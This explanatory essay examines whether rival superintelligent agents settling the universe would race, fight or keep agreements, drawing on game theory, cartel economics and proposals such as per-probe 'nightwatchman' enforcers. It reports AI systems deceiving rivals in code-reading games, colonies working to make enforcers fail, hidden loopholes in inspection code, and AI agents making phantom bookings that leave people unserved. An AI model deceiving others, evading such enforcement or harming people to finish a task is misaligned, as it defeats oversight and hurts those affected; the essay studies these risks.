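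At these speeds a grain of dust can destroy a small probe, and the thin gas between the stars heats the probe's front intensely. Heavier probes can carry more shielding, but Sandberg expects radiation and drag to set a speed limit eventually. Near that limit, extra fuel adds almost no speed.

Launching intergalactic probes would take few resources compared with those the probes could reach. One solar system holds enough to launch them at a γ of 2. At an extreme limit, where γ is 100 million, a civilisation would have to gather matter from a region 464 times as wide, using the resources of at most about 100 million solar systems. The reachable universe has roughly 10^22 stars. At a γ of 3.7, or 96 per cent of light speed, a single solar system's worth of mass could launch more than 5 million kilograms of probes towards each of those stars.

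Sandberg concludes that large-scale settlement need not waste a significant share of resources. In his model, probes can fly straight to distant galaxies, so selection acts over far fewer generations than in Hanson's.

### Why the richer side can win everything

Being able to reach high speeds with little energy does not help an agent that starts with fewer resources than its rival. Suppose two groups start from the same place at the same time and can see each other's plans. The richer group can send a probe of equal mass to every target its rival chooses, use more energy to launch it, and arrive first everywhere. The poorer group could send fewer, faster probes to a few good targets, but the richer group could see this and do the same. Sandberg finds that the poorer group's chances depend on secrecy or on the speed limit. When neither side can go any faster, each probe becomes a "lottery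 ticket", and the richer group can send more probes.

A small early difference could therefore decide the race. In *The strategy-stealing assumption*, Paul Christiano (2019) generalizes Shulman's idea. He proposes that for any strategy an AI with the wrong aims could use to influence the long-run future, a similarly sized group of humans could use an analogous one to gain about as much influence. Christiano allows that AIs might have a one-time advantage if they care more about the distant future than people do. Wei Dai, another writer on AI alignment, objected that even a one-time advantage could mean losing much of the universe's potential value.

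In Sandberg's race, an agent that spends half its resources on pleasure before the launch may lose the whole universe, not just half of it, even if it then races with perfect discipline.

However, investing before the race can make up for a poor start. In one of Sandberg's examples, a group with 80 per cent of a solar system's resources flies straight to a target 200 light years away and arrives in 240 years. Its rival can reach only 55 per cent of light speed, so it would need 361 years to fly there directly. If the rival first settles nearby stars and pools their resources, it can arrive in 214 years. This works only if the gathering lasts at least seven years but no more than about 40. The richer group could have prevented this by claiming the nearby stars itself.

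### If more fuel always buys more speed

All this assumes that a probe is inert during its flight. A probe might instead collect gas and dust on the way, build copies of itself, and carry a society of minds that works on making it faster. It would have to bring any matter it kept up to its own speed, which means throwing other matter backwards. Later travellers would find that debris hard to use, and the faster the first probes went, the more matter they would spoil. A large part of the reachable universe could end up as rocket fuel, and the minds on board could have little time for anything except improving their rockets.

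The incentive to go faster would be strong. Going from 99 to 99.9 per cent of light speed takes 3.5 times the kinetic energy, but it saves 91 million years over 10 billion light years, ignoring the expansion of space. But collecting the fuel requires detours and perhaps stops. If these added more than 0.9 per cent to the trip, a probe flying straight there at 99 per cent of light speed would arrive first.

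How much the Eudaimonians must burn to keep pace depends on whether there is a practical speed limit that takes few resources to reach. If there is, they can match any rival by burning a tiny fraction of what they will eventually own. If more fuel always adds useful speed, they can still keep pace, but they may have to burn most of what they are racing for. Sandberg's limits from dust and radiation make the first case more likely, though some of them would disappear if engineers found materials stronger than ordinary molecules.

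### Agents that want less

An agent might also hold back because it has little use for more resources. Vallstrom (2026) argues in *Cooperative Evolutionary Pressure and Diminishing Returns Might Explain the Fermi Paradox* that resources often bring diminishing returns, meaning benefits that grow more slowly than any root of the amount (square root, cube root and so on). In the typical case, benefits grow logarithmically, so going from one star to 1,000 brings as much benefit as going from 1,000 to a million. People's life satisfaction also rises roughly logarithmically with income.

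Because of diminishing returns, those who have plenty lose little by sharing. A hunter with more meat than he can eat can feed a neighbour, who may feed him after an unlucky week. Vallstrom therefore expects cooperation to increase with wealth, and suggests that advanced societies and superintelligent AIs may have no incentive to colonise whole galaxies, even though probes flying at a tenth of light speed could settle the entire Milky Way in about half a million years. This would explain the Fermi paradox, the puzzle that we see no sign of aliens although the universe seems to have had plenty of time to produce them.

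This answer to the takeover argument has a serious gap, because agents that stopped expanding would be outgrown by any that did not. An agent that counts happy lives gets twice as much from two galaxies as from one, so its returns don't diminish. A single lineage with that aim, or one of Locusts, could fill the galaxy even if everyone else were content with what they had. The empty sky is only weak evidence here, as it is with Hanson's model.

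Vallstrom also points out that evolution doesn't always favour fast breeding, and that human birth rates have fallen as wealth has risen. The Hutterites are an exception.

Diminishing returns matter more for bargaining. If an agent's benefit rises with the logarithm of the number of stars it holds, a galaxy of 10^11 stars gives it half the benefit of owning all 10^22 stars. It would give up most of the other stars in exchange for fairly modest security.

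### Competition that rewards cooperation

Another reply is that hard competition may not reduce agents to a single ruthless type. Plankton compete fiercely in a sea that looks much the same everywhere, yet no single species has taken over. Energy that an organism puts into one ability isn't available for another, so species specialise, and each new species creates openings for others. As a type becomes common, other types also gain more by exploiting it, an effect biologists call frequency-dependent selection.

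Cooperation can be a way to win. A group whose members help each other can beat a larger number of loners, and it lasts longer if its members get angry at cheats. Competition probably produced human kindness and fairness in this way. Artificial agents under similar pressure might develop something people would recognise as values.

For restrained agents to keep pace, the agents would need roughly equal power and something to gain from each other. They would have to meet repeatedly, remember how others behaved, communicate well and be able to punish cheats. They might also need limited intelligence, because "do not steal" is a useful rule for a mind that can't calculate when stealing would benefit it. A superintelligent agent might be able to calculate this every time.

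The frontier doesn't meet most of these conditions. Colonists flying apart at near light speed may never meet again, can exchange few messages and have little to trade except information. Settled regions behind the frontier meet more of them, since neighbours there stay neighbours for billions of years. Ecology therefore gives some reason to expect variety and cooperation after the race, but much less reason to expect them during it. Variety also isn't enough to produce kindness, as the diversity of plankton shows.

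### Aims that cannot wait

Agreements can help only if every side would gain from one. Carlsmith (2025), in *Video and transcript of talk on can goodness compete*, uses this point to separate two problems that people often confuse. If Eudaimonians race against agents that want paperclips, both sides lose whatever they burn, so both would prefer a slower race. Locusts wouldn't, because they have no later use for what they burn. They might burn a galaxy to reach the next one 1 per cent faster, and an offer to save it wouldn't tempt them. If such waste really does make them faster, copying their strategy fails, because Eudaimonians who burned everything would have nothing left to enjoy.

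Carlsmith admits that he chose the Locusts because they are the hardest case, and that the process that produces real competitors may never produce Locusts. He also doubts that their world would be worthless. They would have to build spaceships and outthink their rivals, and any mind that can reflect on itself may be conscious. He still considers a very bad outcome plausible enough to justify limits on agents like these, even though whoever enforced the limits might become a tyrant.

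More ordinary values can also put an agent at a disadvantage if it has to act on them during the race. The table applies Shulman's test to several things an agent might care about.

| Concern | Can it wait until after the race? |
|---|---|
| Filling galaxies with happy lives | Yes, if the agent is patient |
| Art and leisure | Mostly, unless the probes' own minds need them |
| Not lying or stealing | No, because rivals may gain by doing both on the way |
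| Protecting fragile biological people | No, because they could die before the race ends |
| Preventing suffering in the minds that run the probes | No, because those minds work during the race |
| Preventing value drift | No, because changed copies may not want to change back |

In *Why we may expect our successors not to care about suffering*, Buhler (2023) develops the point about suffering in reply to Shulman. He compares two groups of agents who value pleasure: cautious ones, who also want to avoid suffering, and reckless ones, who don't mind it at all. Both can postpone creating happy minds, but only the cautious agents have to check whether the software that speeds up settlement can suffer. They also have more to lose from conflict and value drift, since a small error could turn a plan for happy minds into one for miserable ones. If they joined the reckless group to moderate it, they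 would slow it down and lose influence within it. Buhler is deeply uncertain how strong this effect would be.

The strength of this case depends heavily on timing. While technology is still improving, an agent can be cautious without falling behind. Sandberg calculates that in a race over a billion light years, waiting a year is worthwhile if it makes the probes faster by a billionth of light speed. An agent could spend that year thinking about ethics while its engineers improved the engines.

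Once the engines stop improving, each year an agent spends thinking delays its arrival at every star by a year. In the earlier example, where arrival times vary by about a year, an agent that delayed for 1,000 years would lose practically every contested star to a rival from the same starting point. A founder with no rivals could wait just as long and lose less than one part in 5 million of the volume it could reach. The best time to settle difficult moral questions is therefore before the first launch, while there is still only one agent.

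Shulman's strategy protects what an agent wants to do with resources, but not a wish not to take them, which is the hardest thing to postpone. The six agents in the opening example had a rule to leave the stars beyond a certain distance alone, and an agent can't race to those stars now and leave them alone later. The closest it could come is to land a small probe at each star to guard it, and use nothing there. That would save the stars from Locusts if defence takes few resources, but the agent would still have settled every star that the rule was meant to leave unsettled.

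Winning territory also doesn't make it safe to wait before using its resources. Sandberg notes that most of the value of resources may lie in using them in the very far future, and that using them too early could reduce their value by a factor of 10^30. Shulman pointed out that a colder universe would allow much more computation from the same energy, but that the need for defence might interfere with plans lasting trillions of years. An agent that feared its neighbours might burn its stars at once to get some use from them. Sandberg warns that settlement could cause major waste if the settlers lose contact before anyone has established good ground rules.

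## The case that superintelligent agents could keep an agreement

Yudkowsky thinks it is foolish to count on conflict between superintelligent agents that would all do better by cooperating. If 20 minds far more capable than any human's can see that mutual defection is worse for all of them, he expects them to find a way to avoid it, perhaps one that no human has thought of. Critics reply that a claim this strong needs something like a theorem, and that pointing to the agents' intelligence is not enough. Yudkowsky concedes that no proof could cover every possible group of 20, because some would include a defector.

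The prisoner's dilemma supports the critics. Both agents in the earlier example know that each would get 3 if both held back and 1 if both grabbed, and they still grab. Greater intelligence wouldn't change that calculation. To cooperate, the agents need some way to make each one's restraint depend on the other's.

Yudkowsky has the stronger argument on whether agents could gain from an agreement: they usually could. Two agents with exactly opposite aims would have nothing to bargain over, but agents that want different things rarely have exactly opposite aims. An agent that wants paperclips and one that wants happy lives would both rather toss a coin for the universe than fight a war that each was equally likely to win and that destroyed half of it.

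### Why rational agents still fight

The political scientist James Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asks why states fight when both could save the cost of the war by settling beforehand. Suppose two agents dispute 100 stars. Agent A would win a war 60 per cent of the time, and fighting would cost each side the equivalent of 10 stars. A can expect 50 stars from war, after costs, and B can expect 30. Any division that gives A between 50 and 70 stars is therefore better for both than fighting. In general, A's share has to lie between

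*p* − *a* and *p* + *b*,

where *p* is A's chance of winning and *a* and *b* are the costs of war to A and B, as shares of the prize. As long as war costs something, this range is never empty.

Fearon gives two main reasons why rational leaders might still fail to reach a bargain that both sides prefer to war. He finds a third reason, that some prizes can't be divided, less convincing because the parties can usually take turns or offer something else in exchange. Agents competing for stars could also divide them easily.

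One reason states fight is that they have private information about their strength that only fighting can reveal. Before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904, many Russians had a low opinion of the Japanese army. Japan couldn't correct this by announcing that its army was good, because a weak state would have said the same. It could have explained how it planned to win, but that would have helped Russia counter the plan.

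The other reason is that the parties may be unable to commit to an agreement. Fearon imagines two gunslingers who would each most like to shoot the other in the back, but prefer peace to an open gunfight. Without a sheriff, neither can credibly promise to leave the other alone. Repetition doesn't help, because the first betrayal kills the victim, who then can't retaliate.

The advantage of striking first can leave no workable bargain. Suppose that A would win 75 per cent of the wars it started, but only 45 per cent of those B started. A would need at least 65 of the 100 stars to prefer peace, and B would need at least 45. Both would still do better by settling than by fighting, but whatever division they chose, one of them would gain by breaking it.

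A change in relative power has a similar effect. Suppose A's chance of winning a war will rise from *p* this year to *q* next year and stay there. B knows that A will then demand more, and A can't bind itself not to. B does better to attack at once if

*wq* − *p* > *b*(1 − *w*)²,

where *w* is the weight B gives to next year relative to this one, and *b* is now the cost of war to B, measured in years of owning the whole prize. Let *w* be 0.99, so that owning the prize forever is worth 100 years of owning it now. If A's chance is about to rise from 50 to 60 per cent and a war would cost B 10 years' worth, B can expect 40 years' worth from attacking. It would get less than 31 by waiting, even if A let it have everything for the first year.

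This is a problem for the argument that superintelligent agents would cooperate because they are patient. Patience makes it easier to sustain cooperation through the threat of later punishment, but it also makes a temporary concession worth less to an agent that expects to decline. An agent whose neighbour grows slightly faster than it does every century is in B's position.

Superintelligence would remove some causes of war, such as bad forecasts. Assadi gives the example of the First World War, which the German, Russian and Austrian leaders might have avoided if they had realised it would not stay limited. Agents might also demonstrate their strength without exposing their weak points by using zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic method of showing that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Light delay would limit this, since a proof about a fleet 50 light years away is 50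 years old when it arrives.

But greater intelligence would not ease the commitment problem unless it also gave the parties a new way to bind themselves to an agreement. In Fearon's models of the problem, the parties already make no mistakes, keep no secrets and understand each other's motives perfectly.

### Three ways to keep competition from deciding the future

Assadi names three conditions that could each stop competition from determining the future. A world government could ban practices that give an advantage but nobody wants. Strong multilateral coordination could do the same without a world government. If defence were much easier than attack, each community could ignore its competitors and live as it liked, as the hunter-gatherers of the Andaman Islands did before ships could reach them.

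If competition decides the future whenever all three are missing, its probability is at least

P(no government) × P(no coordination) × P(no defence advantage),

where each probability assumes that the conditions before it have failed. Someone who gives each condition an even chance has to accept at least a one-in-eight chance that competition will decide. To get below 1 per cent, they would have to be more than 78 per cent confident of each one. Assadi adds that a world government that lasted a million years and then broke up would have ruled for only a small part of the future. The problem would also return whenever civilisations from different planets met.

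Light delay weakens a central government, and a defence advantage protects settled stars but not unclaimed ones, so much depends on whether agents can coordinate without a ruler. Assadi's example is the fishing community of Alanya in Turkey, which in the 1970s limited the number of licences and divided its waters into numbered spots. The fishers drew lots for their starting places and moved along by one spot each day, so everyone got a turn at the best ones. They enforced the system themselves, which was easy because anyone who took the wrong spot would find its rightful user there that morning. Agents light years apart can't watch each other like this, so they would need to know in advance what the others were going to do.

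### Agreement by reading each other's programs

One way a software agent could learn whether another will cooperate is by reading its code. *Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) builds on the fact that a computer program is both a set of instructions and a text that other programs can read. In its version of the prisoner's dilemma, each player submits a program that will choose for it, and each program can read the other. One such program cooperates if the other program is identical to it and defects otherwise.

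If both agents in the earlier example hand in this program, the texts match, and each gets 3. If one hands in anything else, the texts differ, and the other agent's program grabs. The agent that switched then gets at most 1, so neither gains by switching. Tennenholtz calls this a program equilibrium. It makes cooperation stable even when the agents play only once and can't punish each other in later rounds.

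The method extends to any number of players and to almost any bargain. Each program does its part if all the programs match. If one differs, the others hold its player to the lowest payoff they can force on it. Tennenholtz proves that programs of this kind can support every achievable outcome that gives each player at least that minimum. Some of these outcomes are very unfair. In the example, A could grab two thirds of the time while B always showed restraint. A would average 4.33 and B would average 1, which is no more than B could get by grabbing. Neither player would gain by switching programs.

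Requiring identical text also makes cooperation fragile. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) gives the example of a program that defects against a copy of itself because the copy's code has an extra, irrelevant comment. Copies of one founder would have this problem as soon as one of them fixed a bug. A program could instead simulate its opponent, but if the opponent does the same, neither simulation ever finishes unless something interrupts the loop. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer's *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* studies programs that do work by simulating each other. These programs therefore respond in the same way to any two opponents that act alike.

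### How two programs can prove that they will cooperate

*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) replaces the comparison of texts with a search for a proof. Its program FairBot reads its opponent's code and looks for a proof that the opponent will cooperate with it. FairBot cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise.

When two FairBots meet, each seems unable to cooperate until the other does. Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic from the 1950s, resolves this apparent deadlock. It applies to formal systems that include basic arithmetic. If such a system can prove "if P has a proof, then P is true", it can also prove P.

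1. Let P be the statement that both FairBots cooperate.
2. Suppose P had a proof. Each program would then have a proof that the other cooperates, so both would cooperate and P would be true.
3. Step 2 uses only what is written in the two programs, so the formal system can prove it. In other words, the system can prove "if P has a proof, then P is true".
4. By Löb's theorem, the system can also prove P.
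5. Each program finds a proof that the other will cooperate, and so both cooperate.

Two copies of FairBot cooperate, although mutual defection looks just as consistent at first, because each cooperates when it finds a proof that the other will, and Löb's theorem guarantees that such a proof exists. A program that checks only proofs up to a certain length also cooperates with its own copy if the limit is high enough. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) translates the theory of such limited programs into Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof.

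FairBot is much less fragile than Tennenholtz's program. It cooperates with versions of itself written in other programming languages, and with some that use different systems of logic. No opponent can exploit it if its logic proves only true statements. So two agents could repair and redesign themselves for a million years and still cooperate, as long as each could prove what the other would do.

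FairBot also cooperates with programs that would have cooperated even if it had defected. Barasz and colleagues consider this wasteful and describe PrudentBot, which cooperates with FairBot and with itself but defects against programs that cooperate unconditionally. They compare such programs to a cold virus, since a patient owes the virus nothing for not mutating into something worse. PrudentBot would defect against an agent that left unclaimed stars alone whatever its neighbours did.

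Barasz and colleagues answer "no, not yet" to the question of whether intelligent agents will therefore cooperate in a single prisoner's dilemma. The computations could take impossibly long. Larger groups add a bargaining problem, because three agents that can read each other's code may still disagree about how to divide a prize. Above all, the proofs assume that agents can exchange code with perfect reliability.

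### Whether the code shown is the code that runs

A proof about a program is useful only if that program is the one in control. An agent four light years away can transmit its code, but the transmission doesn't show what the agent's machines were running when it was sent, or whether that has changed in the four years since. To check, its neighbour would need an on-site inspector that the agent could neither fool nor rewrite.

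Even code that both sides can examine may hide a trick. Assadi describes a 2015 contest whose entrants wrote software for checking nuclear warheads before their destruction. The software had to look honest to expert readers but let a state pass off fakes as real warheads, so that it could keep more weapons than a treaty allowed. The winning program changed how many bytes the check compared, which let an object with a tiny amount of nuclear material pass. A stricter programming language might have ruled out this trick, though the parties could still misunderstand what the software would do. Superintelligent inspectors would find more tricks than people can, but the code's designers would be superintelligent too.

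Assadi also doubts that future agents will be easy to understand. If they resemble today's neural networks, they may learn little more about themselves from their code than a person learns from a brain scan. They could redesign themselves to be more transparent, but he sees no reason to be very confident that technology will help openness more than deception.

Partial openness may be enough for some cooperation. Duclaux and colleagues tested programs that receive only a belief about which program they are facing. They found that with more transparency, more cooperation was stable, and more survived when successful programs spread and unsuccessful ones died out. *Parametric Open Source Games* (Todorov, ten Napel and Müller, 2026) studies selfish learners whose behaviour depends partly on each other's settings, and calculates how strong this link must be before the learners move towards cooperation.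 With the payoffs in the earlier example, suppose that whenever A becomes slightly more likely to show restraint, B's likelihood rises by a fraction *k* as much. Starting from mutual grabbing, A gains by moving towards restraint if *k* is above one quarter. It keeps gaining all the way to full cooperation if *k* is above two thirds.

### What happens when language models play

In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) tested whether language models can read strategies and write their own. They gave models the code of 239 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked whether each strategy would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperated. The best model was right 88 per cent of the time when the researchers hid the strategies' names, and 84 per cent when they scrambled every name in the code.

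They then had copies of one model, Kimi K2, write programs to play against each other. After each match, each copy could read its opponent's last program and revise its own. The researchers told some copies to cooperate without deceiving anyone, some to deceive where it helped, and some simply to score as many points as possible. The deceivers didn't do much better than their opponents, and all three types generally scored highest against the cooperators.

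Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner simulated a population in which higher-scoring types spread, and the outcome depended on the game. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, either cooperators or deceivers could take over and remain stable. In a game about collecting coins on a grid, the models whose only objective was points always displaced the other two types. After the first match, the programs also read their opponents' code less and relied more on how the opponents had behaved.

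These experiments show that mutual inspection works well enough to try, but they involved only two players at a time and guaranteed that the code was genuine. They also used 2025 models, whose training data probably included many discussions of the prisoner's dilemma. Superintelligent agents would read code much better, but that wouldn't help them choose between the fair and unfair bargains that Tennenholtz's theorem allows.

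Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026), in *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*, consider this choice central to the problem. They call an agent solipsistic if it is trained as though the world doesn't respond to it. Such an agent learns to exploit regular patterns in other agents' behaviour, and the harder it exploits them, the faster the others change. In one of their examples, competing AI systems make phantom restaurant bookings to secure tables for their users, and the restaurants' systems respond by overbooking. Every system does its own task well, but hundreds of people can't get a meal while many tables are empty.

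Trivedi and colleagues argue that even a superintelligent agent may fail to predict these reactions, because a new kind of agent creates situations with no precedent, others will react to the prediction itself, and the number of possible combinations soon becomes too large to handle. They also argue that selection favours cooperation only under certain conditions, including repeated dealings with partners that an agent can identify.

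FairBot is a partial counterexample, because two FairBots predict each other and end up cooperating. But their designers gave them the right rule in advance, which supports the view that cooperation has to be part of the design. Trivedi and colleagues write mainly about AI systems among people and institutions on Earth, and some of their arguments, such as the need for public consent, don't apply to rival star systems. Copies of one founder are also an easier case than strangers, because the founder could train them together and settle on one bargain before any of them left.

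### An enforcer on every probe

A founder could send along a mechanism that makes distant agents keep their word, rather than trusting them to do so. Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, describes such a scheme in *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026). The term "nightwatchman" comes from the philosopher Robert Nozick's "nightwatchman state", which only enforces contracts, protects property and defends its people.

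Forethought argues that punishment from afar can't keep order between galaxies. If an aggressor conquered one galaxy, its neighbours might not find out for millions of years. Each would then prefer to strengthen its own defences and leave others to punish the aggressor. The scheme is therefore designed to prevent violations where they would occur.

Every probe that left the solar system would carry a superintelligent nightwatchman, which would keep enough power to defeat anyone else in the new colony. To do this, it might have to watch all large industry and every new superintelligent AI. It would let no probe leave without a copy of itself on board and would stop any probe that broke the rules against wasteful racing. Otherwise, the colonists could live as they liked.

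Forethought wants the nightwatchmen to guard against three harms that a single rogue colony could cause even if every other star could defend itself. The colony could start a race that burned up stars for speed, or create suffering on an astronomical scale within its own borders. It might also find a way to destroy everything, for example by setting off vacuum decay, a hypothetical change in the state of space that would spread at the speed of light and destroy all matter in its path. Each harm might be very unlikely in any one place, but the Milky Way has about 100 billion stars. If each star had a colony and one colony in a billion went wrong, about 100 would.

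The nightwatchmen could also make trade possible. Forethought imagines a deal between Earl, on Earth, and Andy, in the Andromeda galaxy. Earl agrees to fill some of his computers with pleasure for its own sake, which Andy values, and Andy agrees to run digital copies of Earl in return. From a distance, Earl can't tell which kind of mind Andy's computers are running. If Andy cheated, Earl would keep his side of the deal for about two million years before he found out. With a nightwatchman at each end, both could ask for local enforcement, and neither would have to trust the other.

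The scheme resembles Bostrom's proposal to give every probe a desire to obey a singleton's laws, but it separates the enforcer from the settlers. The settlers' values could change freely, provided the nightwatchman's stayed the same. Inheritance, one of Lewontin's conditions for natural selection, would also work against the acquisitive variant, since any colony that reproduces must also copy the rules.

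The nightwatchmen would have to be extraordinarily reliable, and Forethought asks for 100 per cent reliability. Suppose that one nightwatchman in a billion fails and that, independently, one colony in a billion would abuse such a failure. Across the 10^22 stars of the reachable universe, about 10,000 colonies would still escape. The real figure could be much higher, because the colonies that most want to escape would work hardest to make their nightwatchmen fail.

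The nightwatchman's designers could also corrupt it by hiding a loophole in the first version, which every later copy would inherit. Forethought wants nightwatchmen to accept new rules from legitimate authorities, for instance after a vote or the discovery of a new danger. Anyone who could forge or capture these updates would control every colony the updates reached. Even a genuine update would take 100,000 years to cross the Milky Way, and nightwatchmen on opposite sides would enforce different laws in the meantime.

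An accidental bug could be as bad as sabotage. If all the nightwatchmen were identical, one fault could endanger every settled star. Different designs would fail in different ways, but using more of them would raise the chance that at least one was faulty, and one rogue star system might be enough to cause a catastrophe. Forethought sees no way to avoid this trade-off. It suggests that the nightwatchmen could switch themselves off once every reachable star is settled and the galaxies have lost contact, though this would leave nothing to prevent suffering. Forethought would probably oppose the scheme without a guarantee that the nightwatchmen would enforce only a narrow set of rules.

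The proposal handles light delay better than any treaty that relies on distant punishment. It works best for a founder that controls every launch. It does not constrain agents from another origin, and a probe that left before the scheme began might be impossible to catch.

### Merging into one agent

Rivals that are already independent would have to build their enforcer together. Assadi mentions Bostrom and Shulman's suggestion that negotiating agents might design "treaty bots", robots that enforce an agreement on their own makers. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) discusses a similar joint force for the United States and China. In the past, a world police strong enough to enforce such a treaty would have been the greatest prize anyone could capture. Forethought thinks AI could change this if both sides could verify the force's motives and make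 them tamper-proof.

It also considers machines that bind each side separately. One kind would retaliate against a breach even when retaliation no longer served any purpose. Another would damage its own side if that side broke the agreement. These devices have the same weakness as an exchange of code, because each party has to verify that the other's machine works as it should.

Agents could go further and merge. Forethought gives the example of the European Union, whose early members gradually combined their trade and competition policies, partly to make war between them unthinkable. Two artificial agents could in principle merge completely by building a single successor that pursued both sets of aims, handing over everything they owned to it, and shutting down. In the dispute over 100 stars, the successor might use 60 for A's aims and 40 for B's. If the agents simply divided the stars,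 A could later use its 60 to try to take the other 40. A merger would remove that risk because A would no longer exist.

The main danger in a merger would come at the handover, when either side could gain by secretly keeping something back. A handover across light years would be harder still, because the parties would have to send trusted delegates to build the successor and then surrender on the delegates' word. The successor would also split again into separate copies as it spread. If the copies all wanted the same thing for the whole universe, they would have little to fight over, but their goals could still drift apart. A merger can therefore end a rivalry between two founders, but the successor's copies would still need error correction or local enforcers to stay united.

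### Fixing the terms before departure

In Hanson's account of cosmic control, the centre eventually loses control of distant colonists, which suggests that a founder has to settle the terms of an agreement before its first launch. It could then put them into every probe. If it waited until a dispute arose, it would need the consent of agents that might already gain by refusing.

Forethought gives a different reason for rivals to agree early: some bargains are possible only while nobody knows who will win. Suppose two powers each have an even chance of ending up with 10,000 units of resources, and the loser will keep 1. If each values resources logarithmically, so that every tenfold increase is worth the same, the gamble is worth only as much to each as a guaranteed 100 units. An equal division would give each about 5,000. Both would accept it unless one side's chance of winning exceeded about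 92 per cent, and a side that was sure to win would have no reason to share.

This example depends heavily on the logarithm. An agent that counts happy lives, and values twice the resources twice as much, would value the gamble at 5,000.5 units, slightly more than the equal division, so it would refuse to divide equally. Such agents would still gain from an agreement that prevented war or a wasteful race, but uncertainty alone would give them no reason to share. This argument is therefore least persuasive to the agents most likely to want the whole universe.

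Early commitment also has drawbacks. Agents may sign before they understand what they want or what they are giving up. Forethought points to Russia in the 1990s, when the government gave every citizen vouchers for a share of the national wealth. Many people who had never dealt with shares and were struggling with inflation sold theirs almost immediately for very little, and a few insiders became extremely rich. A bad agreement over galaxies could last far longer than the effects of those sales.

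Forethought suggests safeguards such as limiting how much anyone can sign away and letting a later, wiser arbiter cancel agreements that were clearly mistaken from the start. The parties could also agree for a fixed period, as the Antarctic Treaty of 1959 did by allowing for a review after 30 years. But an expiry date encourages each side to build up its strength for the next negotiation, which parties at distant stars might not be able to hold at all.

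A founder without rivals can avoid most of this tension by learning first and committing afterwards. Rivals can't do this, but they could agree early on how to divide the stars and decide later what to do with them. Forethought similarly suggests limiting early bargains to ownership.

### Conditions for a stable agreement

An agreement between superintelligent agents spread across space would probably last if all of these conditions held.

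1. Every party expects more from the agreement than from fighting or racing. Agents that want only to expand may not.
2. The parties settle on one bargain out of the many that would be stable, and they do so before they scatter.
3. Each can verify what is actually running on the others' machines, including any changes since the last inspection.
4. No party can gain so much from a surprise attack or from faster growth that it no longer needs the others' cooperation.
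5. Every colony and every new probe inherits the terms, and no probe leaves without them.
6. Whatever enforces the terms locally is stronger than the colonists, almost never fails, and resists capture by its designers or by anyone who sends it new rules.
7. The parties can correct serious mistakes in the terms without giving anyone a way out of them.
8. Agents that never signed are absent, willing to join, or too weak to outgrow those that did.

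## Why cartels collapse and why some last

A cartel is a group of rival sellers who agree to limit output or keep prices high. Courts will not enforce most such agreements, and many now punish them, so members must enforce the agreements themselves. Economists have studied cartels to learn how rivals cooperate without an authority over them, and why that cooperation fails.

Suppose ten firms make the same chemical at a cost of $60 a tonne. If they compete freely, the price falls to $60 and nobody makes a profit. If they all charge $100 and customers buy 1,000 tonnes a month, each firm sells 100 tonnes and earns $4,000. A firm that secretly charged $99 could take every customer and earn $39,000 that month. Every firm has the same temptation, and if they all give in, the price goes back to $60.

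Cheating is only one way a cartel can fail. In their survey of cartel research, *What Determines Cartel Success?*, Levenstein and Suslow (2006) point out that members must also agree on terms and keep out newcomers attracted by the high price. American pasta makers failed to agree in the 1930s, even though the government was letting many industries cooperate. The best price for large, low-cost producers was too far from the best price for small, high-cost ones. Newcomers defeated the American salt producers, who formed the country's first known price-fixing cartel. The salt producers tried many schemes during the nineteenth century, some of them illegal, but each collapsed within a year or two.

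### When cheating does not pay

A cartel faces a repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which the threat of losing future profits can deter cheating. Let π be the profit the whole cartel makes in one period and *N* the number of equal firms. The discount factor, δ, is the value today of one unit of profit next period. A firm that keeps to the agreement forever gets

π/*N* + δπ/*N* + δ²π/*N* + … = π / (*N*(1 − δ)).

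A firm that slightly undercuts the others takes the whole profit, π, for *L* periods. Then the others find out and start a price war that leaves it with nothing. Its total is

π + δπ + … + δ^(*L*−1)π = π(1 − δ^*L*) / (1 − δ).

Honesty pays at least as well as cheating if 1/*N* is at least 1 − δ^*L*, which is the same as

δ^*L* ≥ 1 − 1/*N*.

*The Economics of Tacit Collusion* (Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues, 2003) derives this condition for any number of firms with a one-period delay, and for two firms with any delay. The formula above combines the two cases. The table shows the lowest discount factor at which the cartel can hold.

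| Number of firms | Others react after 1 period | Others react after 10 periods |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.933 |
| 3 | 0.667 | 0.960 |
| 10 | 0.9 | 0.990 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 0.999 |

If a period is a year, ten firms that react after one year can sustain the cartel at any discount rate up to 11 per cent. If they need ten years to react, the rate can't be higher than about 1 per cent. For large groups, the highest workable rate is roughly 1/(*NL*), where *N* is the number of firms and *L* is the delay, so doubling either one roughly halves the rate.

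Some evidence suggests that real cartels respond to discount rates in this way. Levenstein and Suslow (2015), in *Price-Fixing Hits Home*, studied more than 500 cartels that the US Department of Justice prosecuted between 1961 and 2013. The cartels were more likely to break up when real interest rates were high, which is when future profits are worth less today.

The discount factor needed to sustain a cartel also depends on market shares, entry and growth. With two firms and a delay of one period, the threshold is 0.5 if they split the market equally. A firm with only a fifth of the market has more to gain from cheating and less to lose, so it needs a discount factor of 0.8. If there is an even chance in each period that a newcomer wipes out that period's profit, the threshold for two equal firms rises to 0.67. Growth makes future profits larger than present ones, so the threshold falls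 to 0.45 in a market that grows by 10 per cent each period, though Ivaldi and colleagues warn that growing markets also tend to attract newcomers.

Buyers can use the same logic against a cartel. The US government bought vaccines in bulk, which made each contract larger and left more time between contracts. A firm that undercut its rivals therefore gained more and faced punishment later.

Meeting the condition makes collusion possible but not certain, and the theory does not predict which outcome a particular industry will reach.

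### Detecting a secret price cut

The delay *L* depends on how quickly the other members notice cheating. In *A Theory of Oligopoly* (1964), the economist George Stigler treated detecting secret price cuts as the central problem of collusion. Rivals match a price cut once they know about it, so a cut is profitable only while it stays secret. A cartel that detects cuts slowly has to keep its price close to the competitive level, where members gain less by cheating.

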